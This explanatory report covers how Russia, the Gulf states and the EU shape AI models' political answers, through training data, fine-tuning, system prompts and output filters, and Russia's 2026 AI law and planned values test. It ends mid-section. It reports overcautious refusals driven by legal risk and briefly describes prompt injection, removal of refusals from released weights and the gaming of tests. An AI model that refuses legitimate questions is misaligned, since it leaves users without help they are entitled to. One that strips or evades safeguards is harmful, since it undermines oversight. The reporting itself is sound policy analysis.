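# What Russia, the Gulf states and the European Union require of AI models' values and political answers

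## How a government can influence what an AI model says

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to continue any text it is given. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use these models to answer people's questions, including questions about politics and morals, and governments have begun to take an interest in the answers. Some governments set a values requirement, which is a rule or condition on the moral or political outlook a model must express or respect. Others impose a process duty, which requires a company to assess, reduce and report risks but lets it decide the content of the answers.

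China and the United States are the best-known cases, but Russia, the Gulf states and the European Union have each taken a different approach. Russia's 2026 AI law calls for conformity with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". In the Gulf, state-backed developers build Arabic models and promise to respect local norms. The European Union requires large providers to address risks to elections and public debate, but does not require models to take any particular political position.

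### Five places where an answer takes shape

When a user asks a chatbot whether their president is a good leader, the reply depends on the model's training data, fine-tuning and preference training, as well as the system prompt and any output filter. The first three shape the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The system prompt and output filter are part of the product that a company builds around the finished model.

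A government can first influence a model through its training data. Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that a model begins by learning to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection. If nearly everything in that collection praises the president, praise is the most likely continuation.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, studied how Chinese state media affects models' answers. They searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, and found 3.1 million Chinese-language documents that shared long passages with articles the Chinese state had scripted or curated. These made up 1.64 percent of the Chinese portion, but were about 41 times as numerous as documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged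 from 3 to 24 percent. The team then further trained a small open model, Llama 2 13b, on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Training on other Chinese text had a smaller effect in the same direction. When asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model answered that it was, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

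A state can have this effect on models it does not regulate. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an American model, political questions about China in Chinese and in English. Nine annotators judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable in 75.3 percent of pairs, compared with about half for questions on other subjects. The team also compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its language. Where the press was less free, models leaned further towards the government in the local language than in English. The country comparison is a correlation, and outsiders do not know what data the commercial models were trained on. However, Messing, a member of the team, later found the same pattern in newer models, with a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers.

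Text from freer countries has a slant as well. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the mostly English training data of three open models and found between 1.7 and 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the data had a correlation of 0.88 with the positions in the models' answers, and most of the models showed this correlation after pre-training alone. A government therefore cannot get neutral answers by telling developers not to adjust the model.

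Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on chosen examples. The developer's staff can write the answer they want to a question about the president, whether admiring, balanced or evasive, and train the model on it along with other examples. Few examples are needed. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, wrote answers to 200 economics questions with a free-market slant, in dry academic prose that named no parties or politicians. After training on them, GPT-4.1 also moved to the right on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. Training on a left-leaning set moved it to the left. When the researchers instead put five of the examples in the original model's instructions, its answers shifted in the same direction but less far. A developer who tunes a model on one sensitive subject, for example to please a ministry, may well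 change its answers on other subjects unintentionally.

Preference training moves a model towards the answers that people, or another model, rate higher. If one draft calls the president a great leader and another sets out the president's record and what critics say about it, training makes the kind the raters prefer more likely. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does this using the written character traits listed in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). One trait is to answer so that nobody could tell whether Claude is conservative or liberal. Another is to respect "traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints". The same method would work if a government gave a developer a very different list.

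According to Lin, fine-tuning and preference training change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, and the original training data was never neutral either. Lin therefore calls it a misconception that these methods only cover up a neutral model, though the belief is common.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the provider gives the model before each conversation. A single line telling the model not to volunteer opinions on politicians could change its answer from "yes, an excellent one" to a survey of views. Anthropic reports that its system prompt can substantially change political answers, though it does not always work. A provider can change the prompt without retraining the model, but the prompt applies only to the provider's own product. Businesses that build on Claude through its programming interface may configure it to reflect their own values, within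 Anthropic's usage policy.

The last method is the output filter, software outside the model that blocks or replaces certain questions or answers. It might look for the president's name and replace the model's answer with a stock sentence. Lin describes how filters in the official app of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, interrupt or overwrite answers about the 1989 Tiananmen protests or the status of Taiwan. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that sensitive questions to Qwen3 Max, another Chinese model, returned only error codes, which suggests that a filter blocked the questions before they reached the model.

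An outsider sees only a model's reply and has to infer the cause. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, collected descriptions of 2,371 political figures from 14 models and sorted the refusals. They attributed a refusal to a filter if it was an error message or a denial repeated word for word, and to training if the wording changed each time. They also looked for silent omissions, where an answer leaves out something that most other models mention. Such omissions are unusually visible in DeepSeek-R1 because it writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) documents sensitive keywords that appear in the reasoning but not in the final answer.

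In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out that a filter on a company's servers affects only that company's service, while a restriction in a model's weights is present in every copy that someone downloads. In their experiments, Chinese models, including those with downloadable weights, refused a political request more often when it concerned China than when the identical request concerned a foreign or fictional country. Liu and colleagues do not claim to know which stage of development produced this gap. Restrictions in the weights can be removed after release. Lin reports that independent groups have retrained or edited DeepSeek-R1 so that it answers the questions it used to refuse.

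### Five levers

A government usually influences an AI model through the people who build and run it, and seldom changes the model itself. It has five main ways to influence those people.

A government can allow an AI service to reach the public only if it meets a certain rule. The rule applies to any company that wants users in the country, and the company can usually choose how to comply, whether through the data, the training or a filter. In China, providers file their services with the internet regulator, which announced 73 more filed services in late 2025, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT*.

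A government can also attach conditions to subsidies or public contracts, which a developer may decline if it is willing to go without the money. *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) describes much of Russia's 2026 law as an exchange of this kind, offering state support and perhaps protected markets in return for Russian ownership, data storage in Russia and conformity with traditional values. It is hard to tell from outside how much such conditions change a model. For example, Anthropic published its political bias test in November 2025, four months after President Trump ordered federal agencies not to buy AI with ideological agendas. Fortune (2025) reported unusually strong political pressure at the time, but also that the company had been training Claude for even-handedness since early 2024.

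General speech law, such as a ban on extremism or on insulting officials, applies to everyone who publishes, so it can make a provider liable for a chatbot's answers even if the law never mentions AI. It also affects models less visibly, by deterring people from publishing text that models would learn from. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual model whose developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of its training data, gives the example of Russia's 2023 restrictions on "LGBT propaganda". It argues that Russian-language text on the subject mostly carries the state's view because the law suppresses the alternatives. Legal risk can also make companies overcautious, since a provider that faces penalties for blocking too little but none for blocking too much has good reason to block broadly. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models refused some criticism of the government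 that did not call on anyone to organise.

A state that owns or finances a developer can influence its model without publishing a rule, by appointing the developer's managers and telling them what it expects. Sber, which makes the Russian model GigaChat, is a state-controlled bank. Yandex was Russia's largest private technology company until its owners sold the Russian business to government-approved investors. Outsiders may have no written instructions to read, in which case the model's answers are the main evidence of the state's influence.

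The European Union has chosen to impose a process duty. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which in that law are society-wide dangers from the models themselves. The Digital Services Act imposes a similar duty on very large online platforms and search engines. Under a process duty, the provider decides how its chatbot should answer the question about the president, but it must consider what could go wrong, act on that and account for it to a regulator. The regulator still has some influence, because it can find the provider's precautions inadequate.

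### Four questions, and two points of comparison

Rules that sound alike can differ greatly in practice, depending on who defines the values, what means of influence the state uses, whom the rules bind, and how anyone checks compliance.

Even when a government asks for neutrality, the effect depends on how it defines the term. Trump's order called for neutrality but named diversity, equity and inclusion initiatives as a threat to reliable AI. Neutrality is also hard to check, because a score depends on what the tester decides to count. Anthropic gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides and had one of its own models grade whether each side got equally helpful treatment. Scores ran from 66 percent for Meta's Llama 4 to 97 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic concedes that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias" and that other measures might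 give quite different results.

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", as quoted by Noels and colleagues. A general AI law was still under consideration in 2026, with no official draft out, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. A national standard in force since November 2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, sets numerical thresholds for upholding those values. Providers must reject any data source with more than 5 percent "illegal and unhealthy" content, and at least 90 percent of sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks, which include inciting subversion and harming the national image. A model that refuses every political question would fail,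 because the standard also calls for at least 500 test questions that a model should answer, some of them on China's political system and history.

The United States uses its purchasing power. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) makes "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" terms of new federal contracts for language models. The memorandum exempts national security systems and lets an agency end the contract of a vendor that refuses to correct a violation. It runs until December 2027 unless the office decides otherwise. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) wrote the principles into its purchasing policy in May 2026. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* records that comments on a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, a central federal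 purchasing agency, closed in August. The evidence of compliance comes largely from the vendors' own documents and tests, a weakness that Hickok (2026) criticises.

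## Russia's 2026 AI law and its traditional-values condition

Russia, like the United States, makes its values requirement mainly a condition of benefits that the state controls. Its first law devoted to AI, Federal Law No. 243-FZ of July 2026, creates two official statuses for Russian models, "sovereign" and "national". Developers can choose whether to apply for either. A model with one of these statuses can receive state support, training data and possibly exclusive access to some customers, but it must conform to Russian legislation and to "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". A 2022 presidential decree lists those values, and the law leaves the government to decide how models will be checked against them.

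### From a general AI code to a support law

The Ministry of Digital Development published a much broader draft on 18 March 2026. According to the law firm BGP Litigation's *Закон об ИИ в России* (2026), it covered the development, deployment and use of all AI systems. Another law firm, KKMP, lists seven principles on which the draft was based, including human rights, free will, technological independence and "consideration and respect" for traditional values.

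The draft law had three classes of model: sovereign, national and "trusted". According to www1.ru's *The Ministry of Digital Development has published a draft law* (2026), sovereign and national models had to be built entirely by Russian developers and trained on data from Russian sources. Trusted models would go into a special register and have to meet even stricter requirements. The ministry planned to bring these rules into force in September 2027.

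Lawyers, companies and even bodies close to the government criticized the draft. The critics included the presidential council on civil-law codification, according to the law firm Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Kuteynikov and Popovets write that different interest groups seemed to have drafted separate parts without consulting one another, and that the text gave officials broad new powers while solving none of the industry's legal problems. National Capital's *Government Policy in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the government gave way on training data in May and let developers use any available dataset.

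In June the government replaced the draft with a bill of 13 articles under a new title, "On Supporting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies". The bill kept the traditional-values provision but dropped the trusted class and compulsory labelling of AI-generated content. www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) reported that the government had left liability for a model's output and the regulation of data centres to later by-laws.

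The bill reached the State Duma, the lower house, on 25 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Russia* (2026). Deputies passed it at first reading on 7 July and at second and third readings on 8 July, according to Meduza's *Russia's State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026). The upper house approved it on 17 July, according to Interfax's *Russian Federation Council approves law on developing AI technologies* (2026), and President Vladimir Putin signed it on 26 July. The Duma's speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, said that leaving the specifics to by-laws would save time, according to *Госдума России приняла закон «О поддержке развития технологий искусственного интеллекта»* (2026), a post by praseodim, a user of the technology forum Linux.org.ru. The post also quotes the main clauses of the adopted text.

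The general provisions took effect on 1 September 2026. The rules on the two statuses take effect on 1 March 2027, as does the government's power to reserve certain uses for models with those statuses. A transition period for models already in use runs until 1 September 2032.

### Sovereign and national models

The law applies to large foundation models. The definition that praseodim quotes describes such a model as a computer program that learns from data and performs intellectual tasks at or above the human level. It must find patterns, provide information, make decisions or predict outcomes for goals that a person has set. It must also serve as a basis for other software, handle many tasks and have at least one billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

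One billion is a low threshold, since many models above it run on an ordinary laptop and the leading chatbots use models hundreds of times larger. Foreign models can also fall under the law if their developers offer them to users in Russia. *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) includes ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and China's DeepSeek among its examples, alongside Russia's GigaChat and YandexGPT. But only a Russian company can obtain one of the two statuses. The table follows the clause-by-clause account in Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026).

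| Condition | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | A Russian legal entity under Russian control | The same |
| Data centres | Located in Russia and owned by a Russian entity, both for processing answers and for storing data | The same |
| Conformity | Official confirmation that the model complies with Russian legislation and traditional values | The same |
| Development | The Russian developer determines and changes the model's characteristics at every stage | The Russian developer determines and changes its essential characteristics, such as structure, software and adjustable parameters |
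| Components | The developer can fully reproduce the development process, including training | Components may come from abroad under an open licence |

Lawyers describe the ownership test in different ways. According to Pepeliaev Group, the Russian state, a region, a municipality or a Russian citizen with no other citizenship must control more than half the votes in the company. Thotahewage and Tarasenko instead refer to 50 percent or more of the company's capital. The difference would matter to a firm owned equally by Russian and foreign shareholders.

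The data-centre rule goes beyond Russia's existing law on personal data. Thotahewage and Tarasenko point out that the existing law requires a company to keep Russians' personal data in a database inside the country, but does not restrict who owns the building. A developer that rents space in a foreign-owned data centre in Moscow could comply with the personal-data law and still fail to qualify for either status. The new rule also covers all data, personal or not. It keeps users' questions and the model's replies within the reach of Russian authorities.

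A developer can reach national status by building on a foreign model that anyone can download under an open licence, provided that the developer controls the model's structure and parameters from then on. The government will decide exactly which characteristics the developer must control. This concession matters because many Russian models build on Chinese ones. According to Meduza, an industry source told the Russian outlet RBC in June that Sber's model fits the sovereign category and Yandex's the national one.

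Traditional values appear in the law twice. "Consideration and respect" for them is a general principle of AI regulation, as it was in the March draft, but the law sets no test for it. The second mention, in Article 6, can affect developers directly, because a model qualifies only if it has passed a confirmation of conformity with these values under a procedure set by the government. praseodim considers this the law's strangest novelty, because somebody will have to certify that a model's weights, which are a set of numbers, agree with spiritual and moral values.

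### The values in Decree 809

Putin signed Presidential Decree No. 809 on 9 November 2022, nine months into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It defines traditional values as moral guidelines that shape the worldview of Russia's citizens and pass from generation to generation. It lists life, dignity, and human rights and freedoms. Several values concern the country: patriotism, civic-mindedness, service to the Fatherland, a sense of responsibility for Russia's future, historical memory, continuity between generations and the unity of Russia's peoples. The decree also names strong families, high moral ideals, creative work, mercy, justice, humanism, collectivism, helping and respecting one another, and putting the spiritual before the material.

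Most of these don't matter for practical tasks such as fixing a spreadsheet, but several could affect how chatbots answer questions that people do ask them, as in the following examples.

| Value in the decree | Questions it could bear on |
|---|---|
| Patriotism; service to the Fatherland | Was Russia right to invade Ukraine? Should I sign a contract with the army? |
| A strong family | Can two women raise a child well? Is it selfish not to want children? |
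| Historical memory | Did the Soviet Union share the blame for the Second World War? |
| Unity of the peoples of Russia | Should Chechnya have become independent? |
| Priority of the spiritual over the material; collectivism | Should I leave my home town for a better-paid job? |
| Human rights and freedoms; dignity | How can I legally avoid military service? What may the police do to me at a protest? |

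The list alone does not determine any of these answers, because a liberal democrat and a supporter of the war could both endorse justice, mercy and human rights. Other passages of the decree are more specific and would give a developer more practical guidance. They give Orthodox Christianity a special role in forming traditional values, and name Islam, Buddhism and Judaism as part of Russia's heritage. They describe a "destructive ideology" that includes selfishness, the rejection of patriotism and of large families, "propaganda of non-traditional sexual relations", and the denial of Russia's positive contribution to world history. They also list the actions of the United States and other "unfriendly" states among the threats to traditional values.

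The other half of the Article 6 condition, conformity with Russian legislation, is more definite. Russian law already penalises "discrediting" the armed forces, spreading what the authorities consider false information about them, and promoting same-sex relationships or a refusal to have children. It also bans publicly equating the Soviet and Nazi roles in the Second World War. A developer could work out much of what its chatbot must avoid on these subjects from the laws, without reading the decree. The values condition adds most on questions those laws don't cover, such as whether to leave home for a better-paid job.

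### The complaint that the values are too vague

Large Russian companies and business associations criticised the March draft, and the government accepted only some of their objections. Meduza reported that the clause on traditional values "had drawn questions", but it stayed in the final text.

A developer could reasonably object that engineers can fine-tune a model to avoid a particular claim, but they cannot tell from "high moral ideals" which claims to avoid. The values can also conflict, and the decree does not rank them. Suppose a mother asks how her son can apply for civilian service instead of the army, which the Russian constitution allows. A helpful answer respects human rights and freedoms, but an official who puts service to the Fatherland first might mark it down. The developer cannot know which view an assessor will take, so its safest choice may be to make the model refuse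 the question.

Abstract values can be tested. China's national standard turns its "Core Socialist Values" into a list of risks with a required pass rate, so developers can at least prepare for it. Russia's law has no equivalent yet. On 9 October 2026 Tatyana Matveeva, who heads the presidential office responsible for information technology, said that officials were drafting the by-laws on national cultural and spiritual values, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Разрабатываются подзаконные акты о духовных ценностях в искусственном интеллекте* (2026). They plan to turn the decree's list into a benchmark with the industry's help.

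This may well resolve the vagueness, but it also means that officials will settle the most contested part of the law without a parliamentary vote, and could later change the test in the same way. Batulin, an expert quoted by praseodim, thinks the main danger is the growing number of by-laws, which small developers lack the resources to follow.

### What a developer gets in return

The government will decide what support holders of the two statuses receive. Thotahewage and Tarasenko say it could include money, property, guarantees and information. According to praseodim, holders also get access to training data, including data from federal information systems that other developers cannot use.

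Article 10 adds a copyright exemption for sovereign and national models only. A developer may train such a model on protected works without the owners' permission if it obtained its copy lawfully, or if the work is publicly available with no technical barrier to access. By praseodim's reading, other developers can safely use only openly licensed text, such as Wikipedia, or must negotiate with each rights holder. A large language model needs far more text than a company could license piece by piece, so the exemption may be worth more to a developer than a subsidy.

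In return, status holders must secure their models, set rules for operating them and keep technical documentation that lets others assess the models' safety. The law provides for liability in general terms, but the authorities had not set specific penalties by early August, according to the law firm sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026).

The law also lets the government name cases in which only sovereign or national models may be used. The bill's explanatory note refers to "sensitive" areas such as government information systems, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko has spoken of "critically important fields". If the government included everything covered by Russia's 2017 law on critical information infrastructure, the requirement would affect much of the private economy, since that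 law applies to banks, hospitals, transport, energy and telecommunications, among other industries. Thotahewage and Tarasenko warn that a broad list would force the organisations concerned to abandon foreign models.

If an organisation already uses a model on 1 March 2027 and processes and stores the data in Russia, a later restriction will not apply to it until 1 September 2032. A hospital that runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own servers could therefore keep it for more than five years after the rule begins, but the exemption would not cover a hospital that sends its questions to a server in California. This gives organisations that expect their sector to be restricted a reason to install a foreign model before March 2027.

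### Whether the condition amounts to a mandate

In September 2026 Grigorenko stressed that the law introduces no bans (Feshchuk, 2026, *Зампред Григоренко*). He said it allows the state to direct its support to Russian developers and to require Russian models in certain industries. The law's text supports his claim about bans. A company may build a model, decline to have its values checked and sell it to any customer outside the reserved areas. Russians may also keep using foreign models, and the law does not subject those models to a values check.

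The condition is effectively mandatory in a reserved area, because a ministry there will have to use a model that has passed the check. A developer that wants the ministry's business will therefore have to submit to the check. The American rules on federal contracts work similarly for government purchases, but Russia's government could go further and extend the condition to purchases by private companies.

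Kuteynikov and Popovets name four companies that lead Russian model development: Sber, Yandex, T-Bank and the telecoms company MTS. All four depend on state licences, contracts and goodwill, so the status is voluntary for them mainly in a formal sense. Sber, which the state controls, is very unlikely to refuse a status that seems designed for it. A small firm with private customers could ignore the status if it can do without the copyright exemption.

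The law does not require consumer chatbots to run on a sovereign or national model, but the values condition could still reach ordinary users through Sber's and Yandex's chatbots. The status belongs to the model, and a developer that has adjusted a model to pass the check has little reason to pay for a second, less restricted version for the public.

### The case for domestic values

Putin has argued for Russian models on cultural grounds for years. In November 2023 he called Western models "xenophobic" and accused them of "cancelling" Russian culture, according to Meduza's *'Cancellation in the digital space'* (2023). Two years later he said that language models can influence people's worldviews and that Russia could not accept a critical dependence on foreign ones, as TASS's *Russia cannot allow critical dependence on foreign AI technologies* reported.

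Putin made the argument most fully on 26 November 2026 at AI Journey, Sber's annual conference in Moscow. He said that a model trained on "someone else's values" imperceptibly suggests them to millions of people and shapes their consciousness and "value code". He also said that a model can pass its own traits and preferences through data to another model with a similar architecture (Parlamentskaya Gazeta, *Путин указал на опасность обученной на чужих ценностях ИИ-модели*, 2026). He claimed that research that year had confirmed what had earlier been an intuition, and concluded that Russia must set its own standards for the safety, quality and behaviour of its models (Telyashev, *Путин предупредил об угрозе навязывания чужих ценностей через нейросети*, 2026).

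Good evidence supports part of this argument. Waight and colleagues showed that training text can shift a model's political answers, and that state media has done so even in models made abroad. The remark about data resembles what researchers call subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's output picks up that model's preferences even though the output never mentions them. They observed this mainly when both models started from the same base model. This research does not show that the answers then change the values of millions of users, as Putin also claims.

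The evidence also counts against the law's design, which allows a national model to be built from a foreign one. If a model inherits values from its training, such a model starts with foreign values, and its Russian developer has to train them out or hide them with a filter. A stricter law would have barred these models but left Russia with very few that qualify. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) describes the statute as an unintended admission that the country has almost no sovereign AI.

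Putin's own remedy was more Russian data, and he urged public authorities and scientific and cultural institutions to digitise more material for training. He said that the sovereignty of "our thinking" was at stake. Kommersant's *Путин призвал обучать ИИ-модели на отечественных ценностях* (2026) quotes him as wanting to preserve Russia's identity and also to prove the advantage of its values, an aim that goes beyond protecting Russians from foreign influence.

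Six days later Boris Rapoport, a Kremlin official, told a congress of political consultants more bluntly that the state needed to quickly build its preferred ideology into AI, according to Meduza's *Ethics abroad, control at home* (2026). By his count, more than half of the Russians who use AI rely on foreign models. If so, the new condition does not apply to the models most of them use. Meduza also describes a parallel effort to make foreign chatbots harder to access without banning them.

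### Security doctrine or industrial policy

Some critics see the law mainly as a way to protect the regime. The Ukraine Crisis Media Center, based in a country at war with Russia, argues in *Sovereign Intelligence* that Russian models serve the regime's "ontological security", meaning its need for a stable account of what Russia is. On this view, traditional values counter Western pluralism, and building them into models is a form of defence.

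Russian documents support much of this reading. Decree 809 describes itself as a strategic planning document on national security. The AI law lists the safety of the individual, society and the state among its aims. The Federal Security Service, the main successor to the KGB, is helping to draft the conformity procedure. In his November speech, Putin mentioned foreign values alongside a more familiar danger, that outsiders might "press a button" and shut down the systems Russia relies on, or secretly use them for their own ends. Kommersant's *Путин* (2026) reported that he also recalled the foreign companies that had pulled out of Russia and left their customers in difficulty.

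Still, most of the statute concerns support for industry, and Denuo calls it primarily an incentive for developers. A government can pay for domestic technology because it fears dependence on foreign suppliers, and also attach conditions to the money because it fears foreign ideas. Grigorenko combined these motives when he said it was important to give Russian AI "its own color" to support its use in critical fields.

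## Russia's proposed test of models against traditional values

The Ministry of Digital Development wants to test whether models conform to Russian legislation and traditional values, as both of the AI law's statuses require. Under a draft resolution it published in late November 2026, a state research institute would give each model a set of test tasks and compare the answers with reference data, partly using other AI models. The tests would start on 1 March 2027.

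The resolution is a draft open for public discussion, and the ministry may change it. It already differs a good deal from the plan that officials and companies discussed in the summer.

### The August talks

In late July and early August, officials and companies discussed a first version of the procedure at Digital Economy, a non-profit through which the state and large firms coordinate technology policy. The business newspaper Vedomosti first reported this on 13 August in *Испытательные лаборатории проверят духовность и нравственность ИИ* (2026). SecurityLab's *Российским ИИ-моделям придется пройти тест на традиционные ценности ради господдержки* (2026) retells that report step by step.

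Under that version, a developer would first check its own model with a common risk-based method. It would then apply for the examination, describing the model's architecture and filters. An accredited laboratory would review the developer's findings and test the model with questions from a shared benchmark and with prompt injection, which means hiding hostile commands in the input to make a model break its rules. The laboratory would send its conclusion to a government commission, and the ministry would make the final decision.

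The state and business would prepare the benchmark together. The ministry would draw up the criteria with the Federal Security Service (FSB) and the Federal Service for Technical and Export Control, which sets rules on information security. Decree 809 already lists the values, so nobody planned a new list.

The two sides had agreed to use several approved laboratories instead of a single appointed organisation, according to CNews's *Российские ИИ будут проверять на духовность и нравственность* (2026). This would have given developers some choice of laboratory. A common benchmark would also have become more important, since laboratories asking different questions could reach different conclusions about the same model.

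The hardest problem was how a laboratory could measure civic-mindedness, justice or historical memory. A columnist for the Pskov News Feed, in *Нейросеть, вы духовная? А историческую память уважаете?* (2026), wondered how many points a model would earn for patriotism. The experts who spoke to Vedomosti wanted one fixed set of test questions, reproducible results, and rules for retesting a model after an update.

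Russia has some experience of judging applicants for state money by these values. The Culture Ministry's *Методические рекомендации по оценке проектов и мероприятий* (2025) tell assessors how to check whether projects and events seeking state support serve the policy in Decree 809. An assessor can read a whole film script before deciding, but an examiner has to judge a chatbot from a sample because it can produce any number of answers. The result therefore depends much more on the choice of questions.

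### Who would write the questions

On 17 August the newspaper Kommersant reported that Yandex had shown the government a concept for a "national dataset" of test tasks and reference answers. A source close to the ministry told the newspaper that Yandex presented it four days before the report, at a meeting of a working group on AI regulation. CNews's *«Яндекс» создает тест для проверки ИИ на соответствие духовно-нравственным ценностям* (2026) adds that a participant in the meeting confirmed the story but said the project was only a concept. Nobody had yet decided who would be responsible for the content of the tests. The industry wanted a joint commission of officials, companies and experts.

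Yandex denied the report the same day. Its press office said that Yandex was one of several companies that had discussed possible approaches at the ministry, but that it had not presented a dataset concept or a set of tests. It said it had only given its opinion that the content of the dataset should be open, in line with generally accepted industry principles. RIA Novosti (2026) printed this denial under a headline stating that Yandex had reported preparing the concept. The city news agency Moskva's headline, *«Яндекс» не представлял концепцию проверки ИИ на духовные ценности* (2026), matched the company's statement.

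Yandex is likely to apply for a status itself, and a developer that writes the reference answers can make sure its own model agrees with them. Making the test's content open would reduce this advantage, since every competitor could read the answers too.

Officials gave few details over the next three months. On 4 November Alexander Zhuravsky, a deputy department head in the presidential administration, said the country had set itself the task of testing models against traditional values. He added that the requirement for AI to comply with those values had to be written into law, according to Tatar-inform's *В АП заявили о планах проверять ИИ на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026). The July law already required this of models seeking a status.

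### The November draft, step by step

On 27 November the ministry announced a package of by-laws on large foundation models. The exiled television channel TV Rain found the values-check resolution on the government's portal for draft regulations and described it three days later in *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026).

A developer would first have to disclose the model's architecture (its basic design) and number of parameters, and confirm that its servers are in Russia. These disclosures help establish whether the model is a large foundation model and whether it meets the law's data-centre rule, but they give no information about its values.

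The developer would then give the examiner unlimited access to the model's application programming interface (API), which lets a program send questions and collect replies automatically. The examiner could ask thousands of questions, then reword and repeat them to see whether the answers change. API access alone does not let anyone inspect the model's weights.

The Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, would test the models. Sostav's *Минцифры разработало правила регулирования и развития ИИ в России* (2026) calls it an independent testing laboratory. The federal budget would pay for the tests, so the institute would have no commercial reason to please developers. It would still depend on the state, because the state funds it and the models would be tested against the state's values.

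In *Разработка безопасного ПО, реализующего технологии ИИ*, presented at a forum on trusted AI in May 2026, Padaryan, Sosnina and Turdakov of the institute said that regulation must rest on what the technology can really do. They observed that people were already ignoring AI initiatives that lacked clear criteria and tools for checking compliance. They were discussing secure software, but the values test will need such criteria and tools too.

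The institute would score the answers using test tasks and reference data, with specialised evaluator models doing part of the scoring. An evaluator model typically receives the question, the answer and the reference material, and classifies the answer as acceptable or not. It can mark thousands of answers quickly, but it will sometimes be wrong.

Finally, the draft requires the tasks to be updated and published openly, but no more than once a year. This limit spares developers from preparing for a new test every few months, but it also slows the institute in fixing a faulty task or replacing one that developers have learned to game.

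According to Sostav, a developer whose model passes the exam would take the institute's conclusion to the ministry. The ministry would check the documents and send them to the security agencies for approval. A government commission on digital development would then decide whether to grant the model official status, on the recommendation of its AI subcommittee. The ministry would list successful models in a register that it plans to make public.

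| | August talks | November drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner | Several accredited laboratories | The Ivannikov Institute |
| Test material | A benchmark prepared by the state and business | Test tasks and reference data, updated and published at most once a year |
| Security agencies | Help write the criteria, and separately check models used in government systems | Approve each application for a status |
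| Final decision | The ministry | A government commission |

The change to a single examiner removes the risk that laboratories will disagree, but a developer that thinks its result is wrong could not get a second examination elsewhere. The security agencies would also have a say over each model, including those that no government system uses.

In August the experts had asked for models to be tested again after an update, but TV Rain's account does not mention this. According to Prime's *Минцифры разработало документы о регулировании ИИ-моделей в России* (2026), under another draft in the package the developer of a national model must be able to retrain it freely, even if this changes what the model does. A few hundred examples can noticeably shift a model's political answers, so a model that passed the test could answer quite differently a few months later.

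The ministry says the package will make AI services safer and help domestic technology develop. An expert interviewed for Business FM's *Эксперт о новых правилах развития ИИ в РФ* (2026) expected it to hinder that development, because companies would face many bureaucratic obstacles.

### An invented test item

An invented example shows how much depends on the reference data. A man writes that the army has offered him a contract as a driver. His mother is dying at home, and nobody else can look after her. He asks whether he should sign.

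Both choices are legal, so Russian legislation doesn't settle the question. Mercy is a reason to stay with his mother, and service to the Fatherland is a reason to sign. Decree 809 doesn't rank the two values, but someone at the institute, or whoever supplies its tasks, still has to write a reference answer. The table shows how a strict evaluator would mark three replies against three possible reference answers.

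| Reference answer | Model advises him to stay | Model advises him to sign | Model explains both duties and leaves the choice to him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring for a dying parent comes first | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| The country's need comes first | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| A good answer names both duties and does not choose | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The decree could justify any of the three reference answers, so the model's score on this item depends on which one the author chose. A more tolerant evaluator might accept all three, but then the item would hardly test anything.

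The reference data could instead be a marking rule, such as "the answer must not belittle military service". All three replies could satisfy that rule. Such rules would make the test more predictable and allow a wider range of answers, because they exclude some answers without prescribing one. TV Rain's report does not make clear which form the reference data will take.

### How a compliant model could fail

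Suppose the test has 1,000 tasks, the pass mark is 95 percent, and the evaluator wrongly fails 5 percent of good answers. These numbers are also invented, since TV Rain reports no number of tasks, pass mark or error rate.

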